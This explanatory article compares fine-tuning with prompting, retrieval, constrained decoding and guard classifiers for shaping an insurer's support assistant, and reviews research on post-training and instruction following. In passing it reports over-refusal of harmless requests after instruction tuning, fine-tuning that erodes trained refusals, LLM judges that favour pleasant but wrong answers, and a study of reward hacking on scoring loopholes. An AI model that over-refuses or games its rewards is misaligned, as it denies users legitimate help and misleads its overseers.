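# Which behaviours to fine-tune into a language model: formats, refusals, house style and domain fluency

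## What fine-tuning changes, and what else can shape a model's behaviour

A large language model is a neural network trained on very large collections of writing to generate text by predicting what comes next. Organisations that use one usually want it to behave in a particular way, such as answering in a fixed layout or avoiding certain subjects. Fine-tuning changes the model itself by continuing its training on a smaller, chosen set of data. Organisations can also leave the model unchanged and adjust what surrounds it: the instructions and documents in the prompt, the software that picks each word, and the filters that check requests and answers. Either approach can produce many of the same behaviours, but their costs and side effects differ.

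Suppose an insurer wants a support assistant for its home-insurance customers. A customer writes that a pipe under the sink burst on Tuesday and that the flat below has a wet ceiling, and asks whether to admit fault to the neighbour. The assistant must produce a claim record in a fixed output format, with fields such as policy number, date of loss, cause and whether a third party is affected, so that the claims software can read it. It must reply in the company's brief, plain house style (an organisation's settled choices of tone, vocabulary, length and layout). It must decline the question about fault, because the insurer does not want it to give legal advice. It also needs domain fluency, which is command of a field's vocabulary, document types and ways of reasoning, as distinct from knowledge of particular facts. In insurance, for example, a burst pipe is an "escape of water" and the "excess"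 is the part of the loss that the customer pays.

### Weights, tokens and one step of training

Before a model can process text, software splits it into tokens, which are common sequences of characters, sometimes whole words but often parts of words. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) examines the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. It has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and 124,439,808 weights, which are numbers set during training that stay fixed while the model is in use. The largest current models have more than a trillion weights. Whether the output is a sonnet or a claim record, the model uses its weights and the text so far to compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software then picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text.

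Training adjusts the weights so that the wanted token becomes more probable. Suppose a claim record has reached the field for the cause of loss, where the wanted next token is "escape", and the model gives it a probability of 0.2, with most of the rest on "leak" and "burst". The loss, which measures the error, is the negative natural logarithm of the wanted token's probability, so it is zero only when that probability is 1. Here it is −ln 0.2, or 1.61. The training software works backwards through the network to calculate which direction of change in each weight would lower the loss, then moves each weight slightly that way. A single step changes the probability very little, but after many steps it might reach 0.8, which would bring the loss down to −ln 0.8, or 0.22.

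The probabilities always add up to one, so as training raises the probability of "escape" from 0.2 to 0.8, the combined probability of all other tokens falls from 0.8 to 0.2. The push on the wanted token's score also weakens as training succeeds. It is proportional to one minus the token's probability, so the push is four times as strong at 0.2 as at 0.8. But the same weights help produce every other answer the model gives, so training it to write "escape" in a claim record can also change text that has nothing to do with plumbing.

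### The training methods

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) applies this step to example answers. Each example pairs a request with the desired answer, and training raises the probability of that answer token by token. The request serves as context but does not count towards the loss. *Cross-Entropy*, a documentation page for Tinker, a training service from the AI company Thinking Machines, explains that the software multiplies each token's loss by 0 or 1, with 1 marking the answers to train on.

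The University of Virginia's *A Lesson Module for Graduate AI Agents Course* applies the method to a toy problem. It trains Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, on seven handwritten pairs to turn English into Pig Latin, so that "banana split" becomes "anana-bay plit-say". Over six steps the average loss falls from about 8.2 to about 0.8, which corresponds to a typical token probability rising from below 0.001 to a little under a half. The model then converts "coffee break", which was not in the training pairs, correctly in some attempts and with slight errors in others. For the insurer, the examples would be customer messages with the right record and reply attached. OpenAI's customer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, reports improvements from 50 to 100 examples, though the right number varies greatly with the use. It recommends starting with 50 well-made examples, adding more if those help,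 and rethinking the task or the prompt if they have no effect.

Continued pretraining uses the same loss as SFT but doesn't divide the text into request and answer, so every token counts towards the loss. The training data is plain text from one field, here perhaps policy wordings, claims manuals and loss adjusters' reports. This method needs far more text than SFT, and the text contains no examples of how to answer a customer.

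SFT data contains only good answers. Preference optimisation uses pairs of answers to the same request, with one marked as better, and trains the model to make the better answer more likely relative to the other. OpenAI's *Direct preference optimization* gives the example of a user asking how cold San Francisco is today. The preferred answer includes the day's high and low, while the rejected one is only a remark that it is not particularly cold. The guide recommends the method for summaries and for the tone and style of chat messages, cases where a reader can often pick the better of two answers more easily than write down the rule behind the choice.

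Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the version in that guide, measures how much the log-probability of each answer has changed since training began. The change is m⁺ for the preferred answer and m⁻ for the rejected one. The loss is −ln σ(β(m⁺ − m⁻)), where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Before training, both changes are zero, so σ gives 0.5 and the loss for every pair is 0.69. The loss falls as m⁺ − m⁻ grows. The setting β controls how far the model can drift from its previous behaviour. When β is large, even a small difference brings the loss close to zero, so further training soon has little effect and the model stays near where it started.

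Reinforcement learning (RL) does not require example answers. The model generates several answers to each request, a grader scores them, and training makes the high scorers more likely. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes a case similar to the insurer's, an assistant that answers questions about a company's security policy in JSON, a text format for structured data. Each answer has two fields, a verdict (yes, no or needs review) and an explanation. A string comparison checks the verdict, a second language model scores the explanation between 0 and 1, and each counts for half of the total score. Where no program can tell good answers from bad, training can use human rankings instead. Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT in 2022 by fitting a separate reward model to people's rankings of answers, then using that model's scores for RL.

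Training methods differ in how they turn a score into an adjustment. In the RL experiments in Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, the software subtracted the group's average score from each answer's score. If four claim records scored 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, the average would be 0.5, so training would favour the first, disfavour the last and leave the middle two alone. If all four scored 0, every difference would be 0 and the model would learn nothing from them. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account of failed training runs, therefore advises getting SFT to work first and giving partial credit when the reward stays at zero.

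Any of these methods can adjust every weight in the model, which is called full fine-tuning, or train only a small set of added weights, such as a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter. LoRA freezes the original weights and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, to a weight matrix W, giving W′ = W + BA. (Implementations usually also multiply the product by a constant.) In the University of Virginia lesson's example, a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns holds 16.8 million weights, and an adapter of rank 32 (the width of the thin matrices) adds 262,144, or about 1.6 per cent. Full fine-tuning of a model with seven billion weights needs over 60 gigabytes of graphics memory, while training an adapter needs perhaps 16 to 20.

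Thinking Machines found that adapters matched full fine-tuning in supervised fine-tuning on small and medium datasets, and in reinforcement learning even at rank 1. They fell behind when the dataset exceeded the adapter's capacity, so the case for full fine-tuning is clearest in continued pretraining on a large body of text. Adapters are also detachable, so one server can hold many of them for different customers, and the insurer can remove its own to restore the original model. While an adapter is attached, the model can still lose earlier abilities, though *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* confirms that it loses less than a fully fine-tuned model.

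### Shaping behaviour from outside

The system prompt is a set of standing instructions placed before the user's message in every conversation. The insurer's might describe the company's voice, list the fields of the claim record and include an instruction to decline legal questions. The insurer can change it by editing a paragraph, and the change takes effect from the next request, but the prompt takes up tokens in every request.

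An instruction in the prompt shifts a model's behaviour but doesn't fully determine it. In *A Cracked Mirror*, Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri (2026) used system prompts to make GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Mistral Medium 3.5 chat at one of seven levels, from very masculine (0) to very feminine (6), and had 1,060 people rate their chat partners on the same scale. Average ratings followed the prompts in all three models but bunched towards the middle, and the prompt for "neither masculine nor feminine" produced an average of 2.73 instead of 3. Some of that bunching would appear on any bounded scale, because a person who misjudges "very feminine" can err only towards the middle. The prompts were also deliberately minimal, and a fuller description of a voice, with samples, might well have a stronger effect.

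A prompt can also include worked examples, each a request with its answer, and the model will tend to continue the pattern. Brown and colleagues typically gave GPT-3 between 10 and 100 of them in 2020. Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, reports that such examples raised GPT-3's accuracy on the trivia test TriviaQA from 64.3 to 71.2 per cent. The insurer could use the same examples for SFT, which would train the weights on them, and could then leave them out of the prompt. Examples in a prompt affect only the current answer, so the insurer must send them again with the next request, but it can replace one as quickly as it can edit the system prompt.

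Retrieval looks up documents when a request arrives and places them in the prompt before the model starts writing. For the customer with the burst pipe, the software might fetch the policy's section on escape of water. Replacing a document in the store then changes the information the assistant works from. Türkoğlu describes a small test by Lewis and colleagues in which a question-answering system searched a 2016 copy of Wikipedia. It correctly answered 70 per cent of questions about the world leaders of 2016 and 4 per cent of those about the leaders of 2018. Swapping the copy changed the answers without retraining the model that wrote them.

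In constrained decoding, software works out at each step of generation which tokens a given grammar or schema allows next and blocks all others. Suppose the field for an affected third party accepts only "true" or "false", and the model assigns a probability of 0.6 to "yes", 0.3 to "true" and 0.1 to "false". The software sets "yes" to zero and rescales the other two to 0.75 and 0.25. The field is then certain to contain a legal value, though not necessarily the right one. The format can be changed by editing the schema. The method needs access to the decoding step, which customers of a hosted model have only if the provider offers it, as OpenAI does under the name Structured Outputs.

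A guard classifier is a separate model that checks text and can block it. It can check the customer's request before the assistant replies, or the finished reply afterwards. The insurer could use one to block any reply that amounts to legal advice. It can be changed by moving its blocking threshold, rewriting its instructions or retraining it, all without changing the assistant's weights. It cannot write the courteous refusal that should replace a blocked reply, so that has to come from the assistant or a stock text.

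### The developer's training and the customer's

Very few customers start from a base model, which has only been pretrained. A base model continues text and does not reliably answer questions; it may respond to one with a list of further questions. The developer therefore puts it through chat training, usually SFT followed by preference optimisation and RL. Verma summarises these stages by saying that SFT teaches form, preference tuning teaches taste, and RL with rewards that a program can check teaches judgment. The model that customers get already has a default layout, a tone and a set of refusals.

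This training takes little computation for how much it changes a model's behaviour. According to figures Türkoğlu cites, SFT and RL for the largest InstructGPT model together took less than 2 per cent of the computation used to pretrain GPT-3. Yet human raters preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those from GPT-3 with 175 billion. Refusals also come largely from this stage. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) compared models from several families before and after instruction tuning and found that they hardly ever refused before it but did so reliably afterwards. The tuned versions also refused more harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, a fault known as over-refusal.

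A customer's fine-tuning comes on top of all this and affects the same behaviours, whether or not the customer's examples mention them. Fine-tuning on a few hundred claims replies in the insurer's voice may weaken the refusals that the developer trained in, even if the examples contain no dangerous requests. OpenAI checks for this by testing each customer's tuned model in 13 safety categories, including self-harm and illicit acts, and blocks deployment if too many answers in a category fail.

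A customer's fine-tuning also lasts no longer than the model it was applied to. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, its schedule of retirements, records that the company closed self-serve fine-tuning to new customers on 7 May 2026 and will accept no new training jobs from existing customers after 6 January 2027. Tuned models keep running until their base models retire, which for GPT-4.1 is 14 January 2027. An insurer starting now would have to train a model with downloadable weights, on its own machines or through a service such as Tinker. If it later moved to a newer model, it could keep its system prompt, schema and document store, perhaps with some rewording, but it would have to repeat the fine-tuning.

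## Why form takes less training than knowledge

Chat training takes far less computation than pretraining, yet it changes how a model answers almost every request. One explanation is that pretraining has already supplied nearly everything the answers need, so chat training only has to select a way of presenting it. If that is right, an organisation can teach a model a format or style with few examples, but should expect to need many more to teach it to know or work out something new.

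### The superficial alignment hypothesis

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls this explanation the superficial alignment hypothesis. The hypothesis is that "a model's knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining". Alignment, the training that follows, teaches the model which formats to use with people, from among those it already knows.

"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" tested the idea by fine-tuning LLaMA 65B, a base model from Meta, on only 1,000 pairs of prompts and answers, about 750,000 tokens in all. The researchers took 750 pairs from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction, wrote 200 themselves and picked 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. The prompts varied widely, but all the answers were in the style of a helpful assistant. The researchers used supervised fine-tuning, without preference optimisation or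 RL.

Crowd workers then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other systems on 300 test prompts. They rated LIMA's answer equal or better in 43 per cent of comparisons with GPT-4, 58 per cent with Google's Bard and 65 per cent with DaVinci003, which OpenAI had trained with RL from human feedback. They also tended to prefer LIMA to a version of the same base model tuned on 52,000 examples.

A few well-chosen examples made a large difference. The 1,000 examples included no conversations, and in ten test chats LIMA failed on 15 of 42 turns. After Zhou and colleagues added 30 sample dialogues and trained again, it failed on 1 of 46. Adding six examples with a prescribed structure, such as a product page with set headings, greatly improved its answers to other requests of that kind, including one for a marketing plan, although only a handful of questions tested this. In experiments with a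 7B model, using up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples brought no improvement, but filtering the examples for quality raised the average helpfulness score by half a point on a six-point scale.

### Which words chat training changes

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2024), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, examined how chat training changes a model's choice of individual tokens. They had the chat version of Llama 2 7B answer 1,000 requests. At every position in each answer, they gave the base version the request and the answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the token the chat model had chosen. That token was the base model's first choice at 77.7 per cent of positions and among its top three at 92.2 per cent. In an answer about the smallest breed of dog, for example, both models ranked "Chihuahua" first.

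Most of the tokens that the base model ranked lower were stylistic, such as "Thank", "However", "Here" before a list, and "Remember" before a closing reminder. Words of apology and refusal were also common. The differences were largest near the start of an answer and shrank as it went on, presumably because once an answer opens in the chat model's style, the rest of that style is easy to predict. Lin and colleagues found that the base model could answer fluently if its reply began with "Thank you for asking! The".

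The comparison somewhat favours the base model, because at each position the base model continues text that the chat model has written. It also weights all tokens equally, although a single wrong digit can make an answer wrong.

### Measuring adaptation by program length

Neither study defined "knowledge" or settled how small a change has to be to count as superficial. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced both ideas with a length. They define a task T as a supply of inputs together with a rule for scoring outputs. For school maths problems, the rule might give 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A program's score on the task is its average over the inputs. The complexity of the task at score δ, given a model with weights θ, is

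C(T_δ | θ) = min { len(P) : score(P_θ) ≥ δ }

Here len(P) is the length of program P in bits, and P_θ is that program with access to the model. The formula gives the length of the shortest program that reaches the score when it can use the model, not counting the model's weights. A program that solved 90 per cent of school maths problems without a model would presumably be very long, since it would have to handle English as well as arithmetic. The restated hypothesis is that, for many such tasks, a short program is enough if it has access to a pretrained model.

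The researchers built three kinds of program. A data program contains training examples, fine-tunes the model on them and then answers the inputs. An adapter program contains the finished weights of a LoRA adapter. A prompt program contains instructions or worked examples and places them before each input. The researchers compressed the text in data and prompt programs with the model itself, so that a token to which the model gives probability p takes up about −log₂ p bits. Text that the model already expects therefore takes up almost no space. For example, the word "escape" in the insurer's claim record would take 2.3 bits at a probability of 0.2 and 0.3 bits at 0.8.

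An idealised calculation shows why form should take few bits to learn. If a model can already produce a million equally likely layouts, picking one takes about 20 bits, because 2²⁰ is about a million, and that choice applies to every answer. A random ten-digit policy number takes about 33 bits, and the next customer's number takes another 33, because the first number doesn't help to predict the second.

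The experiments used the pretrained versions of three open models: SmolLM3 3B, Olmo 3 7B and Olmo 3 32B. They covered English-to-French translation, school maths problems from the GSM8K test, and IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that software can check, such as writing only in lower case. Without adaptation, the models solved between 2.6 and 29.6 per cent of the maths problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, brought Olmo 3 32B to 72.2 per cent, and more than half of that length was the Python script that ran the model. A program of 151 kilobytes brought it to 78.4 per cent. At 16 bits each, the model's weights take up about 64 gigabytes, over 400,000 times the size of the larger program.

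These figures are upper limits on the minimum length, which nobody can compute. They also leave out the work of finding the program. For the maths problems, Vergara-Browne and colleagues trained their adapters on a set of 395,000 examples but counted only the adapter's size. A short program can therefore take a lot of work to find, and an organisation cannot tell from its length how many examples to collect.

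The same measurements show that pretraining makes a good score possible, and that post-training (everything after pretraining, including chat training) greatly shortens the program needed to reach it. With random weights, Olmo 3 7B never got above 1.1 per cent on the maths problems, whatever the program. After pretraining it could reach 67.6 per cent, but only with a program of about 5 million bits, or 625 kilobytes. SmolLM3 needed about 6.2 gigabytes to reach its best score, roughly the size of the whole model. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits, or 1.25 kilobytes, made little difference. Part of that shortening may be specific to these tests, because both models' post-training data included training material for GSM8K and IFEval.

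### Changing only the last layer

Another way to find out how much of chat training is a matter of form is to limit which part of the model can change. A language model's layers turn the text so far into a list of numbers, and a final matrix turns that list into a score for every token in the vocabulary. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) froze all of a Llama 2 base model except this final matrix, which they adjusted to match the Llama 2 chat model's next-token probabilities as closely as possible. Adjusting the matrix can make "To find" a more likely opening than a heading, but it cannot alter how the earlier layers combine the numbers given in a question.

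The table gives their results on GSM8K and a set of harmful requests. It also includes base models given Lin and colleagues' prompt and base models tuned on the LIMA examples.

| Llama 2 version | Maths, 7B | Harmful answers, 7B | Maths, 13B | Harmful answers, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.7% | 66% | 6.6% | 80% |
| Base model with prompt | 4.9% | 7% | 17.7% | 5% |
| Base model tuned on LIMA examples | 5.8% | 84% | 11.4% | 82% |
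| Base model with adjusted final layer | 14.0% | 0% | 22.6% | 0% |
| Chat model | 23.0% | 0% | 32.4% | 0% |

In the 7B model, full chat training raised maths accuracy from 3.7 to 23.0 per cent. The adjusted final layer raised it to 14.0 per cent, recovering about 53 per cent of the gain. Both reduced harmful answers from 66 per cent to zero, though that is little evidence of how well the refusals would survive a determined attack. In the 13B model, the adjusted final layer recovered 62 per cent of the maths gain.

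In one of the maths problems, a customer buys three dozen donuts at $68 a dozen, two dozen cupcakes at $80 and six dozen mini cheesecakes at $55. The base model added the three prices and answered $203. With the adjusted final layer, it set the problem out line by line, as the chat model did, and got the three subtotals right ($204, $160 and $330), but gave their sum as $894. The chat model gave the correct total, $694. The layout improved the answer by making the model work out each subtotal, which suggests that some of the recovered accuracy came from form, but the last addition needed something that a new final layer could not supply.

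These are Llama 2 models from 2023, weak at maths by present standards, so the percentages may not carry over to current models. There is also no strong reason to treat the final layer, a matrix with about 131 million entries in Llama 2 7B, as the boundary between form and substance. When Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried the method on Olmo 3 7B, it produced programs that were neither short nor accurate. Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* that SFT changes the last layers most in models with 1 to 32 billion weights. The layers that change most are evidently not always the best ones to train, though. When the team trained adapters for maths, those in the middle layers alone reached 37.5 per cent on GSM8K, against 28 per cent for adapters in every layer, and adapters in only the top or bottom fifth did worse.

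### Skills that keep improving with more examples

If post-training taught only form, a few examples should bring a model close to its best performance. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tested this by fine-tuning Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral base models on sets of 100 to 10,000 examples. In maths, coding, instruction following and questions that need several steps of lookup, accuracy grew roughly as a power of the number of examples, with no early plateau. Each doubling multiplied accuracy by about the same factor.

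They then used GPT-4o to sort the wrong answers by type of error. The training examples used a format in which the model poses sub-questions, answers them and marks off the final result. Format errors fell sharply within the first 100 examples and then levelled off, while errors of reasoning and arithmetic kept falling as the training set grew. This is probably the most useful result for anyone planning a training set, because it separates learning the format from learning to solve the problems within the same answers.

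The experiment also casts doubt on how Zhou and colleagues measured success. Raghavendra and colleagues tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on the 1,000 LIMA examples and another on 1,000 maths examples. The LIMA copy solved 14.7 per cent of the GSM8K problems and the maths copy 46.5 per cent. But when GPT-4o compared their answers using the instructions from the LIMA study, it chose the LIMA copy's answer 84.4 per cent of the time and the maths copy's 0.24 per cent, favouring a pleasant manner over a correct result. Zhou and colleagues relied mainly on human judges, who may be harder to mislead, but those judges were also choosing the answer they preferred.

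In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) also disputes that a few examples are enough. *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, an essay in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, accepts that a few thousand examples can change a model substantially, but describes the larger effects of post-training as far from superficial. RL on a few thousand maths problems can teach a base model to write out long chains of reasoning, which then raise its scores on many other tests. Lambert's team also raised the average score of one of its own models from 35 to 48 by improving post-training and leaving most of the pretraining unchanged. Lambert nevertheless thinks that post-training mostly draws out abilities that pretraining left latent, which is close to what Zhou and colleagues proposed, so they disagree largely about how much there is to draw out.

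Vergara-Browne and colleagues answer the objection by making the target score part of the definition, so a task can have low complexity at one score and high complexity at another. With Olmo 3 32B, 4,358 bits were enough to score 72.2 per cent on the maths problems. Another 6.2 points took about 275 times as many bits, and even the largest programs brought no substantial improvement beyond that. Raghavendra and colleagues were measuring the gains that take many bits, and Zhou and colleagues those that take few.

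The reply reconciles the findings, but it also makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because Vergara-Browne and colleagues decline to specify how short a program must be or how high it must score. The hypothesis also no longer separates form from skill, since a short program that improves maths supports it as much as one that changes the layout. The claim that form in particular takes little training therefore rests more on the format errors that levelled off after 100 examples and on the stylistic tokens that Lin and colleagues found.

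### A prompt is a short program too

A behaviour that takes so little information can often be supplied with a prompt instead of fine-tuning. A layout that takes a few hundred bits to specify, for example, is as easy to state in an instruction as to train into the weights. In the 2026 experiments, the shortest successful programs were mostly prompts, while data programs did best at middle lengths and adapters only at the longest.

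Lin and colleagues had drawn the same lesson from their token counts. They wrote a fixed 1,011-token prompt, called URIAL, with general instructions and three sample answers in a polished assistant style. OpenAI models then graded the answers from 1 to 5. The Mistral 7B base model with this prompt averaged 4.63, against 4.44 for its developer's fine-tuned version. Llama 2 70B averaged 4.74 with the prompt and 4.67 with chat training. The weaker Llama 2 7B did better with chat training, averaging 4.47 against 4.33 with the prompt.

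Fine-tuning did better in other tests. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* found that base models with the URIAL prompt scored below fine-tuned ones on MT-Bench, a widely used test of conversation, especially when the base model was more capable. Adding well-chosen examples to the prompt narrowed the gap. In Chen and colleagues' Llama 2 results, however, the prompt cut harmful answers to 7 per cent or less, while training on the LIMA examples made them more frequent. The prompt also gave the 13B model a better maths score than the training did. The outcome depends on the particular prompt, training set and test, and none of these comparisons shows a general advantage for either method.

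They also all begin with a base model. The insurer's model has already had its developer's post-training, and for models at that stage Vergara-Browne and colleagues found little benefit in any program longer than 1.25 kilobytes, whether prompt, data or adapter. It therefore makes sense to try a short instruction first. The finding may not apply to the insurer's task, though, because developers had trained those models on material for the tests used, and none has trained a model on the insurer's claim record.

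## Deciding whether to train, prompt or enforce from outside

If a short instruction fails, an organisation can write a better prompt, retrieve documents, add a check in software or train the model. Seven questions help it choose, starting with the easiest to answer. They apply to each behaviour separately, because the same assistant can get its tone from training and its facts from retrieved documents.

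All of them require a way to tell a good answer from a bad one. Dingler (2026), in *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting*, recommends writing a specification and a set of test cases first, so that the same tests can judge a prompted model and a tuned one. The insurer might collect 200 past messages with correct records and acceptable replies, and require the model to get 99 per cent of the records right. Dingler describes a team that fine-tunes without such tests as "guessing twice", about the training data and about whether the result is any better.

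A program should check the model's answers wherever it can. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) cites a test by Harada and colleagues that gave models ten instructions at once. A language model judge passed 65.7 per cent of the answers, but a program passed only 21.3 per cent.

### Does the best prompt already produce the behaviour?

Editing a prompt takes minutes, while fine-tuning requires collecting examples, training the model and deploying it separately. *When to Fine-Tune*, an undated letter to readers by DeepLearning.AI founder Andrew Ng, therefore advises trying prompts and simple multi-step workflows first. The trial should use a current model and a prompt that fully describes the behaviour and includes a few worked examples. If the prompt passes the tests, the main remaining reason to train is to reduce cost.

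If prompting fails, the type of rule may explain why. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) compared the system prompts of an agent that helped people reflect with the agent's behaviour. Rules that software could check by counting, such as length limits, changed the agent's behaviour more than rules about manner did. When the prompt warned more firmly against being too agreeable, validating replies fell from 84 to 52 per cent of turns, though the two studies also had different participants. Rules about challenging the participant had no effect.

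Ng describes two situations in which training often succeeds after a good prompt has failed. In one, people recognise the right behaviour but can't write an unambiguous rule for it. Examples are when to pass a frustrated customer to a manager instead of issuing a refund, and how a particular person talks. In the other, the prompt nearly works, but a chatbot may call the right software function only 95 per cent of the time when the business needs 99 per cent.

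### How many rules a prompt can carry

A prompt that works with five rules may fail with thirty, because each rule adds another chance of failure. If a model follows each of 20 rules 98 per cent of the time and the failures are independent, only 67 per cent of its answers follow all 20. For 95 per cent of its answers to follow all 20, it would have to follow each rule 99.7 per cent of the time.

Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, gave 15 models between 1 and 12 rules at a time, such as writing exactly three paragraphs or avoiding a certain letter, and checked the answers with a program. With eight rules, the models followed each one about 41 per cent of the time on average, but followed all eight in 5.7 per cent of answers. The strongest model, GPT-5.5, followed every rule in fewer than half its answers once it had seven rules, and 12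 of the 15 models dropped below half at three or fewer. Telling models to plan first didn't help. Letting them correct themselves, or taking the best of five attempts, raised the number of rules they could handle by only one or two. Many of these rules are harder than anything in a typical style guide, so the exact thresholds matter less than how compliance declines as rules are added.

*Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) tested longer lists of rules, mostly words to include or avoid in a short essay. Claude Sonnet 5 followed every rule in 94 per cent of answers when given 10 rules, 75 per cent with 20, 24 per cent with 40 and none with 80. Formatting the list as Markdown, plain text, prose or a table made little difference for most of the five models.

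Some failures come from rules that contradict each other. In *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, Anand and Chattaraj (2026) gave three models up to 20 rules drawn at random from a pool of 22. All three followed a single rule about 96 per cent of the time. When given 20 rules, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed 60 per cent of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash 43 per cent and GPT-5-mini 20 per cent. But the rule to output valid JSON is incompatible with nine of the others, including one that requires a Markdown heading, and no training could make a model follow two incompatible rules at once.

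The same researchers had a language model rewrite each prompt once, grouping the rules and noting which took priority in a conflict. Compliance rose by 11 percentage points for GPT-5-mini and 3.3 for Gemini, with no clear change for Sonnet. Reorganising the prompt is therefore worth doing with a weaker model before collecting training data.

Models do much better on tests that only require them to include certain words. For *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) had 20 models write a business report containing up to 500 listed words. The best model included 68 per cent of them when given all 500. Arize's May 2026 rerun, *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*, found that the successors to models that had started dropping words at 200 to 300 did not do so until around 2,000. GPT-5.5 still included 99 per cent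 at 5,000.

The two sets of results are compatible. A model can add a missing word almost anywhere, whereas a limit on sentences constrains the whole answer. The scoring also differs. An answer that includes 99 per cent of 5,000 required words still omits 50, and Eliav would have counted it as a failure. An organisation should therefore decide whether it needs the model to follow all the rules or only most of them.

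Prompts in actual use tend to be long but contain relatively few rules. *AGENTIF* (2025) collected instructions from agent applications and found that they averaged 1,723 words and about 12 constraints, and that models rarely followed the longest ones perfectly. It suggests splitting such a task into smaller ones with shorter instructions. Removing contradictions and using software to enforce rules that can be checked by counting also make a prompt easier to follow. Training can help the model follow the remaining rules. In one study that Kutomanov reviews, RL that rewarded Llama 4 Maverick for meeting every item on a checklist raised its score by 6.7 points.

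### Optimising the prompt automatically

A prompt written by hand may not be the best available, so its failure does not prove that the weights need to change. The survey *Efficient Task Adaptation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the usual way to automate the search for a better prompt, in which one language model does the task and a second, often stronger, model rewrites the first model's instructions.

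Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) developed a widely used version, *GEPA*. It starts with one prompt and runs it on a small batch of tasks. The second model reads the answers, the scores and any written feedback, such as an error message, and proposes a new prompt. If the new prompt scores better on the same batch, GEPA tests it on a separate validation set and adds it to a pool. GEPA picks the next prompt to revise from those that score best on at least one validation task, so the search doesn't keep revising a single prompt that did well early. When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average validation score.

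The researchers compared GEPA with GRPO on the open model Qwen3 8B. GRPO is an RL method that scores each answer against others to the same request. It trained a LoRA adapter over 24,000 trial runs per task, while GEPA used 3,936 on average.

| Task | Original prompt and weights | GRPO | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions needing several documents (HotpotQA) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
| Following instructions (IFBench) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 |
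| Verifying claims (HoVer) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
| Delegating without revealing private data (PUPA) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 |
| Competition maths (AIME 2025) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 |
| Mixed maths (LiveBench-Math) | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 |

The largest gains came on HotpotQA and HoVer, which require the model to search for documents in several steps. For HotpotQA, GEPA's prompt included an instruction to use the second search to find what the first had missed, a strategy that is easy to put into words. Training did better on competition maths, where written advice may help less than practice.

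A later comparison was less favourable to prompts. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) ran GEPA and RL on a larger Qwen3 model in three settings. In two of them, no prompt fully matched RL. RL needed roughly 20 to 160 times as many calls to the model. The scoring rules contained deliberate loopholes, so these were not ordinary business tasks, but the result shows that prompt optimisation cannot always replace training.

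Prompt optimisation can also fix failures of form that look like a lack of ability. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), the prompt optimiser GEPA raised a DeepSeek model's score on the maths test MATH-500 from 85.2 to 90.8 per cent. It added instructions to output only the final answer and to give exact values instead of decimals. These changes turned near matches with the reference answers into exact ones and cut the average response time by 30 per cent. A handwritten prompt raised the score by only two points, which could have been chance.

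An organisation can also change both the weights and the prompt. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026) repeated prompt optimisation at intervals during RL and reached 22.9 per cent on a hard version of HoVer, against 18.7 per cent when all the prompt optimisation came before RL. The weights and prompt had adapted to each other, and the accuracy of the jointly trained weights fell from 21.2 to 17.9 per cent when they were used with a prompt optimised for the original model. A team that retrains its model may therefore have to rework the prompt as well.

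### Is the gap one of form or of missing facts?

Failed answers usually show whether the problem is form or missing information. An assistant that writes "burst pipe" where the claims department writes "escape of water" has a problem of form, while one that gives the wrong excess for a customer's policy lacks a fact. In doubtful cases, a developer can paste the relevant document into the prompt and run the request again. If the answer is now right, retrieval can supply the missing information, and Ng prefers it to fine-tuning for this purpose, with few exceptions.

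If the answer is still wrong when the document is in the prompt, the model may be misreading it or reasoning badly. Training can help with that, but it takes more examples than teaching a layout does, as Raghavendra and colleagues' experiments showed.

### Should the behaviour hold in nearly every call?

Training affects every request, so it suits behaviour that the organisation nearly always wants, such as the insurer's brief, plain voice. *Transmuting prompts into weights* (2025) develops a method for training in such behaviour. The method calculates a small weight change from a batch of answers that the model wrote with an instruction present, and applies it in steps until the weights encode the instruction.

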